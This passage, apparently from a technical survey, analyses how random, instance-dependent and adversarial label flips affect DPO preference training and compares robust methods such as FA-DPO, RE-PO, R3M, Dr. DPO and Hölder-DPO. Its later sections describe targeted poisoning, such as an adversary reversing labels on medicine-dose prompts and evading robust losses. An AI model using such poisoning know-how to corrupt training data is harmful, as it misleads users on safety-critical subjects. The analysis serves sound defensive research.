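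This happens because the three comparisons share one set of rewards. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the gradient with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the model predicts as many wins for each response as it has in the data. With equal numbers of comparisons, a response with a higher reward also has more predicted wins, so the fitted ranking follows total wins. Per round of three comparisons, A wins 0.60 + 0.54 = 1.14 times and B wins 0.40 + 0.857 = 1.257 times, so B is ranked higher. The flips remove some of A's wins against C, and this lowers A's fitted reward.

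B's fitted reward is 0.165 higher than A's, when it should have been 0.405 lower. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the policy's odds of B against A by about 5, whereas training on clean labels would have multiplied the odds of A against B by about 58.

More labels make this worse. With 100 labels per pair, random variation still puts A first about 15% of the time, but with 1,000, B comes first 99.9% of the time.

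The ranking changes once the flip rate on the A–C pair passes 30%. Uniform flips could not cause this mistake at any rate below 50%, because the three pairs are equally common. In the earlier example with four responses, uniform flips caused a wrong ranking only because some comparisons were much rarer than others.

Knowing the average flip rate doesn't help either. The average over the three pairs is 15%, and rDPO at an assumed rate e changes each response's total wins W to

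(W − 2e)/(1 − 2e).

This formula is the same for every response, so the correction doesn't change which response has more wins. At e = 0.15, A's total becomes 1.20 and B's 1.37, and B's lead in reward grows from 0.165 to 0.251. B also ranks first under the noisy-label likelihood at 15%, by about 0.1.

Using the correct flip rate for each pair fixes the ranking. With a 45% flip rate, the corrected target for A over C is (0.54 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.9, which is the clean preference. But labels this noisy carry very little information, and it takes about 276 of them to match one clean label. Deleting the A–C comparisons would work almost as well, because the other two pairs already determine all the rewards. The ramp loss would get the order right without any flip rate, because a single reward function can satisfy all three recorded majorities, but it would not recover the strength of the preferences.

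The example also shows that a remark by Im and Li needs a condition. They expect their guarantee to hold when each label has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε, because the proof controls the number of flipped labels. Even in their setting, which is simpler than the example since every prompt offers the same two answers, controlling that number is enough only if the flips are unrelated to the content of the prompts. Flips that fall mostly on one part of a cluster pull the recorded average away from that part, and this error does not shrink as the dataset grows.

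### Flip rates above one half

If ε(x) exceeds 1/2 on a pair, the majority of its labels favour the wrong response. For example, a 90/10 preference with a flip rate of 70% gives p̃ = 0.34. The majority is then wrong about 84% of the time with nine labels, and more than 99.9% of the time with 99. A constant-rate correction makes the wrong preference stronger. At an assumed rate of 0.2, rDPO's target for the better response is 0.23, which is further from the true 0.9 than the uncorrected 0.34.

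Training could still use labels with a known flip rate of 70%, because the noisy-label likelihood only needs ε(x) to differ from 1/2. When ε(x) is above 1/2, the loss pushes the margin in the opposite direction to the label. At a margin of zero, for example, a label with a 70% flip rate has a weight of −0.2. Xu and colleagues call this self-correction. It helps only if the estimated rate is on the same side of 1/2 as the true rate. If the estimate is wrongly above 1/2, the loss trains against labels that are mostly correct.

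Systematic biases are the obvious source of such high rates, but the flip model covers only some of them. Whatever the flip rate, p̃ always lies between p and 1 − p. In the earlier length example, the records turn a 55/45 preference for the shorter answer into 45/55, which already requires a flip rate of 100%. If the records favoured the longer answer 70 to 30, no flip rate could produce them. A bias like that acts as if it added reward to long answers, so a correction for flips is not suited to it.

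### Why the labels don't reveal the rates

Each pair has one recorded probability, p̃, and two unknowns, p and ε(x). When the flip rate is constant, comparisons among three responses can in principle determine that rate. They can't when each pair has its own rate, because three responses give only three recorded probabilities for five unknowns: two reward differences and three flip rates.

If every flip rate is below 1/2, flips only move the observed preference rates towards 1/2, so with unlimited data we could still learn which response in each pair annotators prefer more often and a lower limit on how often they prefer it. In the example, annotators must prefer B to C at least 85.7% of the time, but the true figure could be 90% or 99%.

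If flip rates can exceed 1/2, even the order is uncertain. The same three recorded preferences would arise if annotators actually preferred B to A 70% of the time, with a flip rate of 75% on that pair and 41% on the A–C pair. We could not distinguish the two explanations with any amount of data.

Researchers studied these problems earlier in classification. Menon and colleagues (2018) examined how label noise affects the model with the lowest loss. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) examined when the data are enough to determine the flip probabilities.

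One solution is to assume that ε(x) depends on only a few measurable features, such as response length, which leaves far fewer unknowns than pairs. But preferences may depend on the same features. Suppose annotators favour the better of two short answers 90% of the time and the better of two long answers 60% of the time. Either they make mistakes on 37.5% of the long pairs, or they find long answers harder to choose between. A model that uses length to predict flips, but assumes that length doesn't affect how strong preferences are, will attribute the whole difference to mistakes.

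Collecting different data is more reliable. If annotators' preferences are stable, asking the same annotators twice works here, as it does for a constant flip rate. Each annotator's two answers would differ 49.5% of the time on the noisy A–C pair and never on the two clean pairs. Asking more annotators once each doesn't help, because that only improves the estimate of p̃.

### FA-DPO: predicting which labels are flipped

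Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu and colleagues presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, estimates ε(x) from features. Its loss is the noisy-label likelihood with a flip rate for each pair:

loss = −log[(1 − ε(x))σ(z) + ε(x)σ(−z)].

A logistic regression supplies the rates:

ε(x) = σ(w·h(x) + w₀),

where h(x) is a list of features and w and w₀ are trainable weights. There are six features:

- the average length of the two responses, and the difference between their lengths
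- the average log-probability of the two responses under the current policy, and the difference
- the average implicit reward of the two responses, and the difference.

The differences are absolute values, so swapping the two responses doesn't change any of the features, and the predicted flip rate is the same whichever response annotators prefer. The log-probability features are supposed to measure how hard a text is to read, but Xu and colleagues don't divide them by length, so these features also largely measure length.

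The policy and the flip model depend on each other. Training starts with ordinary DPO. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so the partly trained policy can help to fit the flip model. After this warm-up, training alternates between updating the flip model for some batches with the policy fixed and updating the policy for some batches with the flip model fixed. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate over the starting model was 70.0% when each step used 20 batches, and 82.9% when the policy step used 50. The method adds little computation, since most of the features come from calculations that DPO already makes.

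Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about this method.

If every flip probability ε(x) is correct and none equals 1/2, the FA-DPO loss on noisy labels has the same minimiser as the DPO loss on clean labels. The proof applies the theorem of Patrini and colleagues to each pair separately. It minimises over the margins directly, so applying it to a real policy also requires that the policy can represent the clean preferences exactly.

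**The flip model is right if the policy is right.** Suppose the policy already predicts the clean preferences, the flips really follow the logistic model with weights w*, and the features are bounded and vary in every direction. Gradient descent on the weights with a small enough step size η then satisfies

‖w_(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖w_t − w*‖²

for some μ > 0, so the squared error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. The proof also requires clean preferences to stay some distance from 50/50, because a 50/50 pair looks the same at every flip rate and reveals nothing about ε(x).

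Xu and colleagues describe fitting the flip model as a convex logistic regression, a description that is exact only when the policy is completely certain about every pair. For less certain policies, the proof of the second theorem establishes the necessary curvature only near w*, so its guarantee requires the weights to start close to w*.

Each theorem also assumes what the other is meant to prove. Neither shows that alternating between the two steps leads from an ordinary starting model to the right policy and the right flip model. Alternating can't do so in general, because reversing every preference and replacing every ε(x) with 1 − ε(x) leaves all the recorded probabilities unchanged. The logistic model can represent both versions, since changing the signs of its weights turns ε(x) into 1 − ε(x). Both versions give the same loss, so the result depends on whether the policy learns mostly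 correct preferences during the warm-up.

### How FA-DPO performed on simulated flips

To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. They first removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs, and then flipped a chosen share of the labels. The test labels had no added flips. Accuracy, in percent, was:

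| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 70.8%, while DPO and rDPO did little better than guessing. FA-DPO also beat both methods on Llama-3.1-8B at the same flip rate, with 78.9% compared with 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for rDPO.

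Much of this is explained by how the flips were made. The experimenters set up a logistic model with random weights on the features described above, adjusted the weights until the model's output was at least 0.8 for the right share of pairs, and flipped the labels of those pairs. The simulated flips therefore came from the same family of models that FA-DPO uses to estimate them.

To make the test harder, Xu and colleagues let FA-DPO use only the length features when they added flips. In one example they plot, the flip probabilities predicted from length alone still explained 87% of the variation in the true ones.

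The threshold also removed the randomness. Every pair above it was flipped and no pair below it was, so the real flip rates were 0 and 1. This is the worst case for DPO and rDPO, because every label on the affected pairs is wrong, but the easiest case for a method that can work out the rule. Random flips at 40% destroy at least 96% of the information in the labels, while flips that follow a known rule destroy none, because the rule can be used to reverse them. That would explain why FA-DPO did no worse with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. However, real annotators are unlikely to be wrong on all long pairs and right on all short ones.

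The generated text improved less than the accuracy did. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO won 69.8% of comparisons with the starting model, against 64.4% for DPO and 57.8% for rDPO. The win rates are also erratic. DPO's win rate rose by eight points when the share of flipped labels went from 20% to 40%. The accuracies are averages over five samples of test pairs, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

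The runs without added flips are closer to ordinary use, because the only errors for FA-DPO to find were any already in UltraFeedback. With all six features, FA-DPO's accuracy was almost five points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was about the same (66.9% versus 67.0%).

### Other ways to treat labels differently

Three other recent methods also treat some labels as more reliable than others:

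| Method | What it estimates | What its theory assumes | What its theory proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO (AAAI 2026) | A flip rate for each pair | A correct flip model, or a correct policy | The other one is then correct |
| RE-PO (ICLR 2026) | A flip rate for each annotator | A correct policy | The flip rates converge to the true ones |
| Meta-reweighted DPO (July 2026) | A weight for each label | Clean labels that cover every pair | The policy learns the clean preferences |
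| PLC-DPO (August 2026) | How far to treat a label as correct, flipped or a tie | No theorem | No theorem |

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, calculates a separate probability that each label is correct. These probabilities would vary even with a single flip rate, because a label that contradicts the policy is more likely to be a flip than one that agrees with it. The flip rates in RE-PO differ only between annotators, so it does not model instance-dependent noise.

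If the policy is correct, the probability of each recorded label is a linear function of the annotator's flip rate. The log-likelihood is therefore concave in that rate and has a single peak, which is why the starting rate doesn't matter in RE-PO's theorem. FA-DPO passes its rates through a sigmoid and loses this concavity.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues had no record of who labelled what, so they treated all labels as the work of one annotator. They note that a pool of annotators with different error rates behaves like one annotator with the average rate. This is true if annotators receive pairs at random. But if one careless annotator labels all the A–C comparisons in the earlier example, using the average rate leads to the wrong ranking. Using a separate rate for each annotator would correct this.

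RE-PO was used to estimate a separate flip rate for each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref. It raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B. No run used a single shared rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separate rates contributed. By RE-PO's estimates, most annotators were almost perfectly reliable and a minority were much less so. Some of that minority may be careless, but others may have unusual tastes, since annotators took opposite sides on more than a third of the pairs in MultiPref.

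Some of the labels to which RE-PO assigns a low probability of being correct do look wrong. One prompt asked for only a number identifying the topic of a text. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number, then invented and answered more questions, several incorrectly. The rejected response gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at about 4%.

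**Meta-reweighted DPO.** *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* multiplies each label's DPO loss by a learned weight. If labels for A have weight g⁺ and labels for C have weight g⁻, the learned log-odds are

log(p̃/(1 − p̃)) + log(g⁺/g⁻).

The right weights therefore exist for any pattern of flips. On the noisy A–C pair, the clean odds are 9 and the recorded odds are 1.17, so labels for A need about 7.7 times the weight of labels for C.

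In the theorem, these weights are the ones that give the policy the lowest loss on clean labels after it trains on the weighted noisy labels. The theorem holds for any flip rates, including those above 1/2. But it assumes that the clean labels cover every pair and match the clean preferences exactly, and someone with such labels could train on them directly.

The practical version uses no clean labels. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and checks whether the policy's confident judgements about the two responses stay the same. This may expose memorised labels but not a consistent bias. A policy that has learned to prefer long answers will still prefer them after the translation, because the responses don't change.

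The tests used only uniform random flips, so they don't show whether the method can handle uneven ones. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones.

**PLC-DPO**, by Cho and colleagues, allows for a third possibility besides correct and flipped labels, which is that the two responses are about equally good. It measures how far each label's margin is above or below the recent average. A high margin counts as evidence of a correct label, a low margin as evidence of a flipped one, and a margin near the average as evidence of a tie. The loss mixes three parts, which push the margin in the recorded direction, in the opposite direction, and towards zero, respectively. Training starts as ordinary DPO and introduces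 the mixture gradually.

The method compares each margin with the average, so it also treats labels with a positive but below-average margin as partly flipped. This may be why the total flip weight is so high. It was 27% when 5% of labels were flipped and 47% when 30% were. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights are not a count of the errors in a dataset.

The flip weights do help identify flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped label had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. But on data without added flips, the weights predicted disagreement with an independent reward model slightly better, at 78%. A reward model also disagrees with honest minority preferences, so PLC-DPO probably reverses some of those too. The tie weight should protect pairs on which annotators are divided, but it is barely higher for them. In MultiPref,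 it averaged 9.0% when annotators disagreed and 8.1% when they were unanimous.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, the most of any method tested. rDPO won 55.5%, and RE-PO was slightly behind DPO with 49.2%. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, RE-PO beat DPO by three to seven points on AlpacaEval 2, and rDPO did worse than DPO on both models. Both sets of experiments used versions of UltraFeedback, among other data, so differences in training settings and judges may matter as much as how each method models the flips.

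## What changes when an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt?

Unlike an annotator who makes accidental mistakes, an adversary who wants to change a model's behaviour on one subject would choose which labels to corrupt. In the strong corruption model, which Zhou and colleagues apply to preference data, the adversary inspects the whole dataset, including the labels, and can then change any labels they choose, up to a fraction α of the total. The error bounds for this model include a term that depends on α and doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows, and no choice of loss can remove it completely. Several newer losses are designed for corruption between random flips and this worst case, but their guarantees mostly cover much milder corruption.

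### The same budget does more damage when it is concentrated

A hypothetical dataset has 100,000 labelled pairs, 10,000 of them about doses of medicine, and its annotators prefer the better answer 90% of the time on every subject. Randomly flipping labels with 10% probability lowers that rate to 82% on every subject. Every kind of pair keeps 80% of its signal, since p̃ − 1/2 = 0.8(p − 1/2), where p and p̃ are the rates before and after flipping.

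An adversary limited to the same overall flip rate of 10% can reverse all 10,000 labels about doses and leave the rest alone. The flip rate is then 100% on doses and zero on other subjects, and the dose labels favour the better answer only 10% of the time. An adversary who can read the labels first needs fewer flips, because it can target only the labels that favour the better answer. Flipping 8,000 of those 9,000 labels has the same effect as reversing all 10,000, and flipping 4,000 produces a tie.

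Correcting for a 10% flip rate makes this worse. rDPO's target for the better answer becomes 0 on doses and 1 on the untouched subjects, so every margin diverges, and the margins on doses diverge in the wrong direction.

### Error that no method can avoid

The tie shows why some damage is unavoidable. Suppose annotators prefer answer A on doses 90% of the time, and an adversary changes 4,000 votes so that the records split evenly. If annotators had instead preferred answer B 90% of the time, an adversary could have produced the same split with the same budget. A learner who sees only the records can't tell these two cases apart, so in at least one of them the trained policy gives the worse answer at least half the time. In that case, corrupting 4% of the labels leaves at least 5% of all prompts with the worse answer. An adversary with a smaller budget can do the same to a proportionally rarer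 subject, so the unavoidable loss of reward is at least of order α.

More data doesn't help, because the number of labels the adversary can corrupt grows with the dataset. Labels from a source outside the adversary's reach would help, since they could distinguish between preferences that fit the corrupted data equally well.

Zhou and colleagues rely on a stronger lower bound of order dα, where d is the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved it in 2022 for offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees numerical rewards instead of comparisons. In their hard example, the adversary needs to corrupt only the rewards. Learning from comparisons is at least as hard as learning from rewards, so the bound also applies to RLHF.

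### How much damage plain DPO can suffer

For log-linear policies, Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the damage. If there are no random flips, their estimator is plain DPO, and the suboptimality gap is at most of order

√κ · (1/γ) · [√α + √(d/n)],

where κ measures coverage and γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, as before. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. With d = 4,096 and α = 0.01, the two are equal at about 410,000 pairs, ignoring constants, and beyond that more data barely improves the bound.

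If the data also vary in every direction of feature space, the parameter error from corruption is at most of order α/(γξ), where ξ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. The same term bounds the reward lost when RLHF simply maximises its estimated reward.

The proof of this second bound divides the gradient by the curvature, as in the proof for random flips. Changing αn labels moves the average gradient by at most α, and the curvature is at least γξ/2 in every direction once n is large enough.

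The √α comes from measuring the error as a root mean square over the training pairs. Suppose an adversary corrupts a fraction α of all the labels, all on one subject that makes up a share w of the data. The recorded preference on that subject shifts by up to α/w, and the margin shifts by the same amount, up to a factor set by the slope of the sigmoid. Averaging the squared error over the dataset multiplies it by w, so the root mean square error is of order α/√w. The error is largest when the adversary picks the smallest subject whose labels it can still reverse. For that subject w is close to α, so the error is of order √α.

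This makes √α realistic for the margins but probably pessimistic for the reward. Reversing the answers on 10% of prompts lowers the reward on only those 10%, so the loss is proportional to α. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their √α doesn't match the lower bound, although it equals the best known result for offline reinforcement learning. They conjecture that α/ξ is optimal. Since ξ is at most 1/d, α/ξ is at least dα, which equals the lower bound apart from the factor 1/γ.

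None of this requires a special loss, and the learner doesn't have to know α. But the theorem only bounds the damage, and the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, d = 4,096 and γ = 0.09, the term α/(γξ) is below 1 only if the adversary controls fewer than about 2 labels in 100,000, even ignoring constant factors.

In December 2025, Weng and colleagues proved stronger guarantees for existing offline algorithms, both for corruption alone and for corruption combined with random flips. They also proved the first such guarantees for online training.

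### When the adversary can also change the responses

An adversary with write access to a dataset could replace the responses as well as the labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the data and rewrites up to a fraction α of the records, including their features. This is harder to defend against than label corruption alone because fake responses can distort the estimate of which directions in feature space the data cover.

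Their defence first estimates the feature covariance with a method that tolerates outliers and filters suspicious records. It then fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which repeatedly keeps the fraction 1 − α of labels most likely under the current reward and refits on them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also tolerates corruption uses the fitted reward. Unlike plain DPO, the method needs a value for α. Trimming also discards genuine minority votes. In the running example with clean labels and α = 0.1, it would remove all 100 votes for B.

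The part of their bound that doesn't shrink with more data depends on coverage:

| Assumption about the data | Growth with α | Value at α = 0.01 | Value at α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction is covered | almost α | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| The target policy's directions are covered | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| A different condition on the target policy's average features | √α | 0.10 | 0.01 |

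The values omit the other factors, which can be large. The fourth root comes more from the algorithm than from the problem. In that case, the robust algorithm estimates only how good a policy is, with an error of order √α. Mandal and colleagues have to derive gradients from these estimates, which means taking another square root of the error. In the last row, a new algorithm supplies approximate gradients directly and so avoids the second square root.

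Under the weaker coverage assumption, Zhou and colleagues get √α instead of α^(1/4) with a much simpler method. They concede that the two results aren't directly comparable, since their adversary can change only labels.

They also found an error in the proof for full coverage. One inequality pointed the wrong way and used the sigmoid's largest slope, 1/4, instead of its smallest slope, γ. The published bound was therefore missing a factor of 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The theorem in a version of the paper dated July 2026 has a factor of e^(2L) that serves as the missing 1/γ, where L bounds the size of the features.

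### Corruption before and after random flips

Real datasets can contain both random and adversarial errors, and then their order matters. Suppose ε = 0.4, so c = 5, and an adversary controls 10% of the labels on the running example's pair, where 900 of 1,000 annotators prefer A.

If the adversary acts before the flips, the clean votes for A fall from 900 to 800. After the random flips, 560 recorded votes favor A, and rDPO's correction gives (0.56 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.8. The error is 0.1, the same as the share of labels the adversary corrupted.

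If the adversary acts after the flips, the 580 recorded votes for A fall to 480. The correction gives (0.48 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.4, an error of 0.5, and the policy learns to prefer the wrong response.

Corruption after the random flips adds more error than corruption before them because the correction amplifies it. At ε = 0.4, the correction counts a recorded vote for A as 3 and a recorded vote for B as −2, so changing one recorded vote moves the total by 5. If a vote is changed before the flips, the flips shrink it like every other vote, and the correction restores it to its original size. In the bounds of Zhou and colleagues, corruption after the flips therefore contributes c√α, or cα/ξ with full coverage, while corruption before the flips contributes √α or α/ξ. The random part of the error is the same in both orders.

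An attacker may corrupt labels before or after the random flips, depending on what they can access. If annotators randomise their answers for privacy, someone who bribes them acts before the flips, while someone who edits the stored dataset acts after them. Corruption after the flips has the stronger effect, as does a participant who skips the randomising step and submits a chosen label. Randomising for privacy therefore makes a dataset easier to manipulate, because it weakens the signal from honest labels but not from labels that bypass the randomisation.

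For a single pair, no loss can avoid the factor c, since clean preferences up to 2cα apart can produce the same records. Zhou and colleagues believe c is also tight in the bound with full coverage, because it matches known results for mean estimation and bandit problems. They are less sure about the √α bound, where they suspect the true factor may be √c, which is 2.2 instead of 5 at ε = 0.4. This would make sense if an adversary with budget α after the flips can do about as much damage as one with budget cα before them, since √(cα) = √c·√α.

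To see whether the order matters for a neural network, they trained gpt2-large with rDPO on about 1,400 synthetic pairs, each with a cautious and a risky financial decision. Llama 3 70B compared the results with the model before preference training. With α = 0.1, the win rates over five runs were:

| Random flip rate | Corruption first | Flips first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
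| 0.38 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The first difference could be chance, but the second is less likely to be. The experiment had no real adversary. The "corrupted" labels were a random 10% of the data, set to the wrong answer, so the two orders differ only in how many labels end up wrong. At the higher flip rate, about 40% are wrong when corruption comes first and 44% when flips come first, leaving 20% and 12% of the signal respectively. That difference in signal would explain the result without any targeting.

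### R3M: a few labels with large errors

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat corrupted labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, was designed for reward models and extends to DPO. Each label gets its own offset δ, which is added to its margin, and a penalty keeps most offsets at zero:

loss = −log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|.

For λ below 1, the best offset is zero if the policy already gives the label a probability of at least 1 − λ. Otherwise, the offset raises the predicted probability to exactly 1 − λ, and the label's gradient weight is λ instead of the larger σ(−z) that DPO would use. R3M is therefore DPO with each label's gradient weight capped at λ.

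The cap also applies to honest minority votes. With λ = 0.2 and clean labels in the running example, the 100 votes for B have a total weight of at most 20. The 900 votes for A balance this weight only when the policy predicts A with probability 0.98, instead of 0.9.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, R3M learns the true reward and identifies the outliers if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, the number could grow from 100 among 10,000 labels to 1,000 among a million. The theorem doesn't cover a constant share of corrupted labels, whether random or adversarial. It concerns the reward model and, as Zhou and colleagues note, doesn't bound the reward of the final policy.

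If the number of outliers does grow that slowly, α and the √α in the bound for plain DPO both go to zero as n grows, so log-linear DPO also converges to the right policy without R3M. The theorem then adds only the identification of the outliers. That result must depend heavily on the theorem's conditions, because Luo and colleagues proved that ordinary flips can't all be found when reward differences are bounded.

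### Dr. DPO: trusting the labels that fit

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use this idea to derive Dr. DPO, with the loss

loss = −β′ log(average of σ(z)^(1/β′)).

Their formula selects the nearby distribution under which the recorded labels are most likely, which is the opposite of the worst-case optimisation they describe. This is sensible for flipped labels, since a true worst case would put extra weight on the labels that are least likely under the policy. In their example, two labels have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and with β′ = 0.1 the first gets a weight of about 2 and the second about 0.

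At the recommended setting of β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability, σ(z), that the model assigns to the recorded labels. Minimising it maximises the average of σ(z), which is the same as minimising the average of σ(−z), the symmetric sigmoid loss. The two losses therefore have the same minimiser over the whole dataset. Uniform flips don't change this minimiser, but it doesn't preserve the strength of preferences. The match is only approximate in training because the average is taken over small batches.

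Larger values of β′ keep some of the strength of the preference. For a pair with its own margin, the learned log-odds equal the recorded log-odds multiplied by β′/(β′ − 1). With β′ = 2, the recorded log-odds of 1.05 in the running example become 2.09, which is close to the clean value of 2.20, but training on clean labels with the same β′ would give 4.39.

Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that the ordinary DPO loss on a hypothetical "ideal" distribution near the data is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. This bound can't hold for every nearby distribution, because it fails for the data distribution itself in their two-label example, where the DPO loss is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17. The bound does hold for the reweighted distribution that the method selects, but that distribution is not guaranteed to be the clean one, so the theorem gives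 no protection against an adversary.

The experiments used random flips. With Pythia-2.8B on the HH data, the accuracy at predicting preferences was:

| Added flips | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO's lead over DPO was 2.6 points without added flips and 3.6 points with 40% of the labels flipped, so most of the lead at 40% doesn't come from resisting the added flips. The win rates, judged by GPT-4, are harder to interpret because Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped, although its accuracy fell by more than seven points.

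### DPO-PRO: a worst case for each pair

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do optimise for a worst case, but only over preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a recorded preference probability p̃ for each pair, for example from several votes or a model's score. An imagined opponent may then choose any probability p with

(p − p̃)² ≤ ρ · p̃(1 − p̃),

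where ρ sets the size of the allowed change. The opponent always moves p against the response that the policy favours. The loss therefore equals the DPO loss plus a penalty of √(ρp̃(1 − p̃)) per unit of margin in either direction, unless p reaches 0 or 1 first.

If the true preference lies within the allowed range on every pair, the policy's loss on the true preferences is no higher than its DPO-PRO loss. This bound covers small adversarial changes to all pairs at once. It does not cover reversed preferences, since moving p̃ = 0.1 back to 0.9 would take ρ = 7.1, and the experiments use values of 0.008 to 0.1. With a single yes-or-no label, p̃ is 0 or 1, so the range has no width and the method is plain DPO.

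The penalty makes the policy ignore weak preferences altogether. At ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero for every pair whose recorded preference is between 35/65 and 65/35. This matters for the results on UltraFeedback, where Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on preference probabilities mixed with their reverses. The win rates against the dataset's chosen responses, scored by a reward model, were:

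| Method | No flips | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

On this measure, DPO-PRO is behind both baselines at ε = 0.3, although the paper's text says it beats them at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO leads only at ε = 0.6.

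A flip rate of 0.6 reverses the majority on every pair, so a model does best by learning as little as possible from the labels. At this rate, all recorded preferences lie between 40/60 and 60/40, and with ρ = 0.1 the optimal policy under DPO-PRO is its starting policy. DPO-PRO leads at this noise level, as we would expect of a method that hardly trains.

A second experiment, on writing reward functions for a public health programme, gave erratic results. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% at ε = 0.3, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%.

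### Hölder-DPO: discarding labels that look impossible

Some losses let a label's influence fade to zero as it contradicts the policy more strongly. Robust statistics calls this property "redescending". Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, build it into Hölder-DPO, whose loss for a label with predicted probability q = σ(z) is

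loss = −(1 + k)q^k + k·q^(1+k),

with k = 2 by default. The next table compares how hard a label pushes under each method, relative to a label with probability 0.5:

| Probability q of the recorded label | DPO | R3M, λ = 0.2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

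Hölder-DPO's guarantee concerns the influence function, which measures how fast the learned parameters start to move when a tiny share of flipped labels enters clean data. This influence goes to zero for flipped labels that are nearly impossible under the clean policy, so the guarantee covers small contamination and blatant errors. To handle larger shares, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the clean policy gives flipped labels almost no probability. That is plausible when preferences split 99/1 but not when they split 60/40, because a flipped label then often looks as ordinary as an unflipped one.

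They also claim that no existing method, including Dr. DPO, has the redescending property, but the table suggests otherwise. Dr. DPO's weight is proportional to σ(z)^(1/β′)·σ(−z), which vanishes as the margin goes to minus infinity, if the average is over the whole dataset. The noisy-label likelihood also gives almost no weight to labels with very negative margins.

At the default setting of k = 2, the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to −1, which makes the loss symmetric. The paper doesn't mention this property, but it is enough to ensure that uniform flips don't move the minimum, whether or not the flipped labels look impossible.

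With 40% random flips, Hölder-DPO had a win rate of 63.1% on Ministral-8B, compared with 58.0% for DPO, 57.4% for rDPO and 60.6% for Dr. DPO. It also estimates the flip rate, but the estimate depends on k. On film reviews with a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% at k = 2 and 44% at k = 8. The estimate of about 25% noise in the HH data also used k = 2, so it deserves caution, even though the method's estimates were nearly perfect in another test with added flips.

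Discarding implausible labels can backfire against a targeted attack. Suppose the adversary flips 4,500 of the 9,000 correct votes about doses, so that 55% of the records on this subject favour the worse answer. Plain DPO learns a weak preference for that answer, with log-odds of 0.20. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO at their default settings have no finite best margin, so they keep strengthening the wrong preference, and the honest votes start to look like outliers and lose their influence. Training on prompts about related subjects may counteract the wrong preference if they share enough features with the corrupted ones, but the experiments with these losses didn't test this because they used only untargeted flips.
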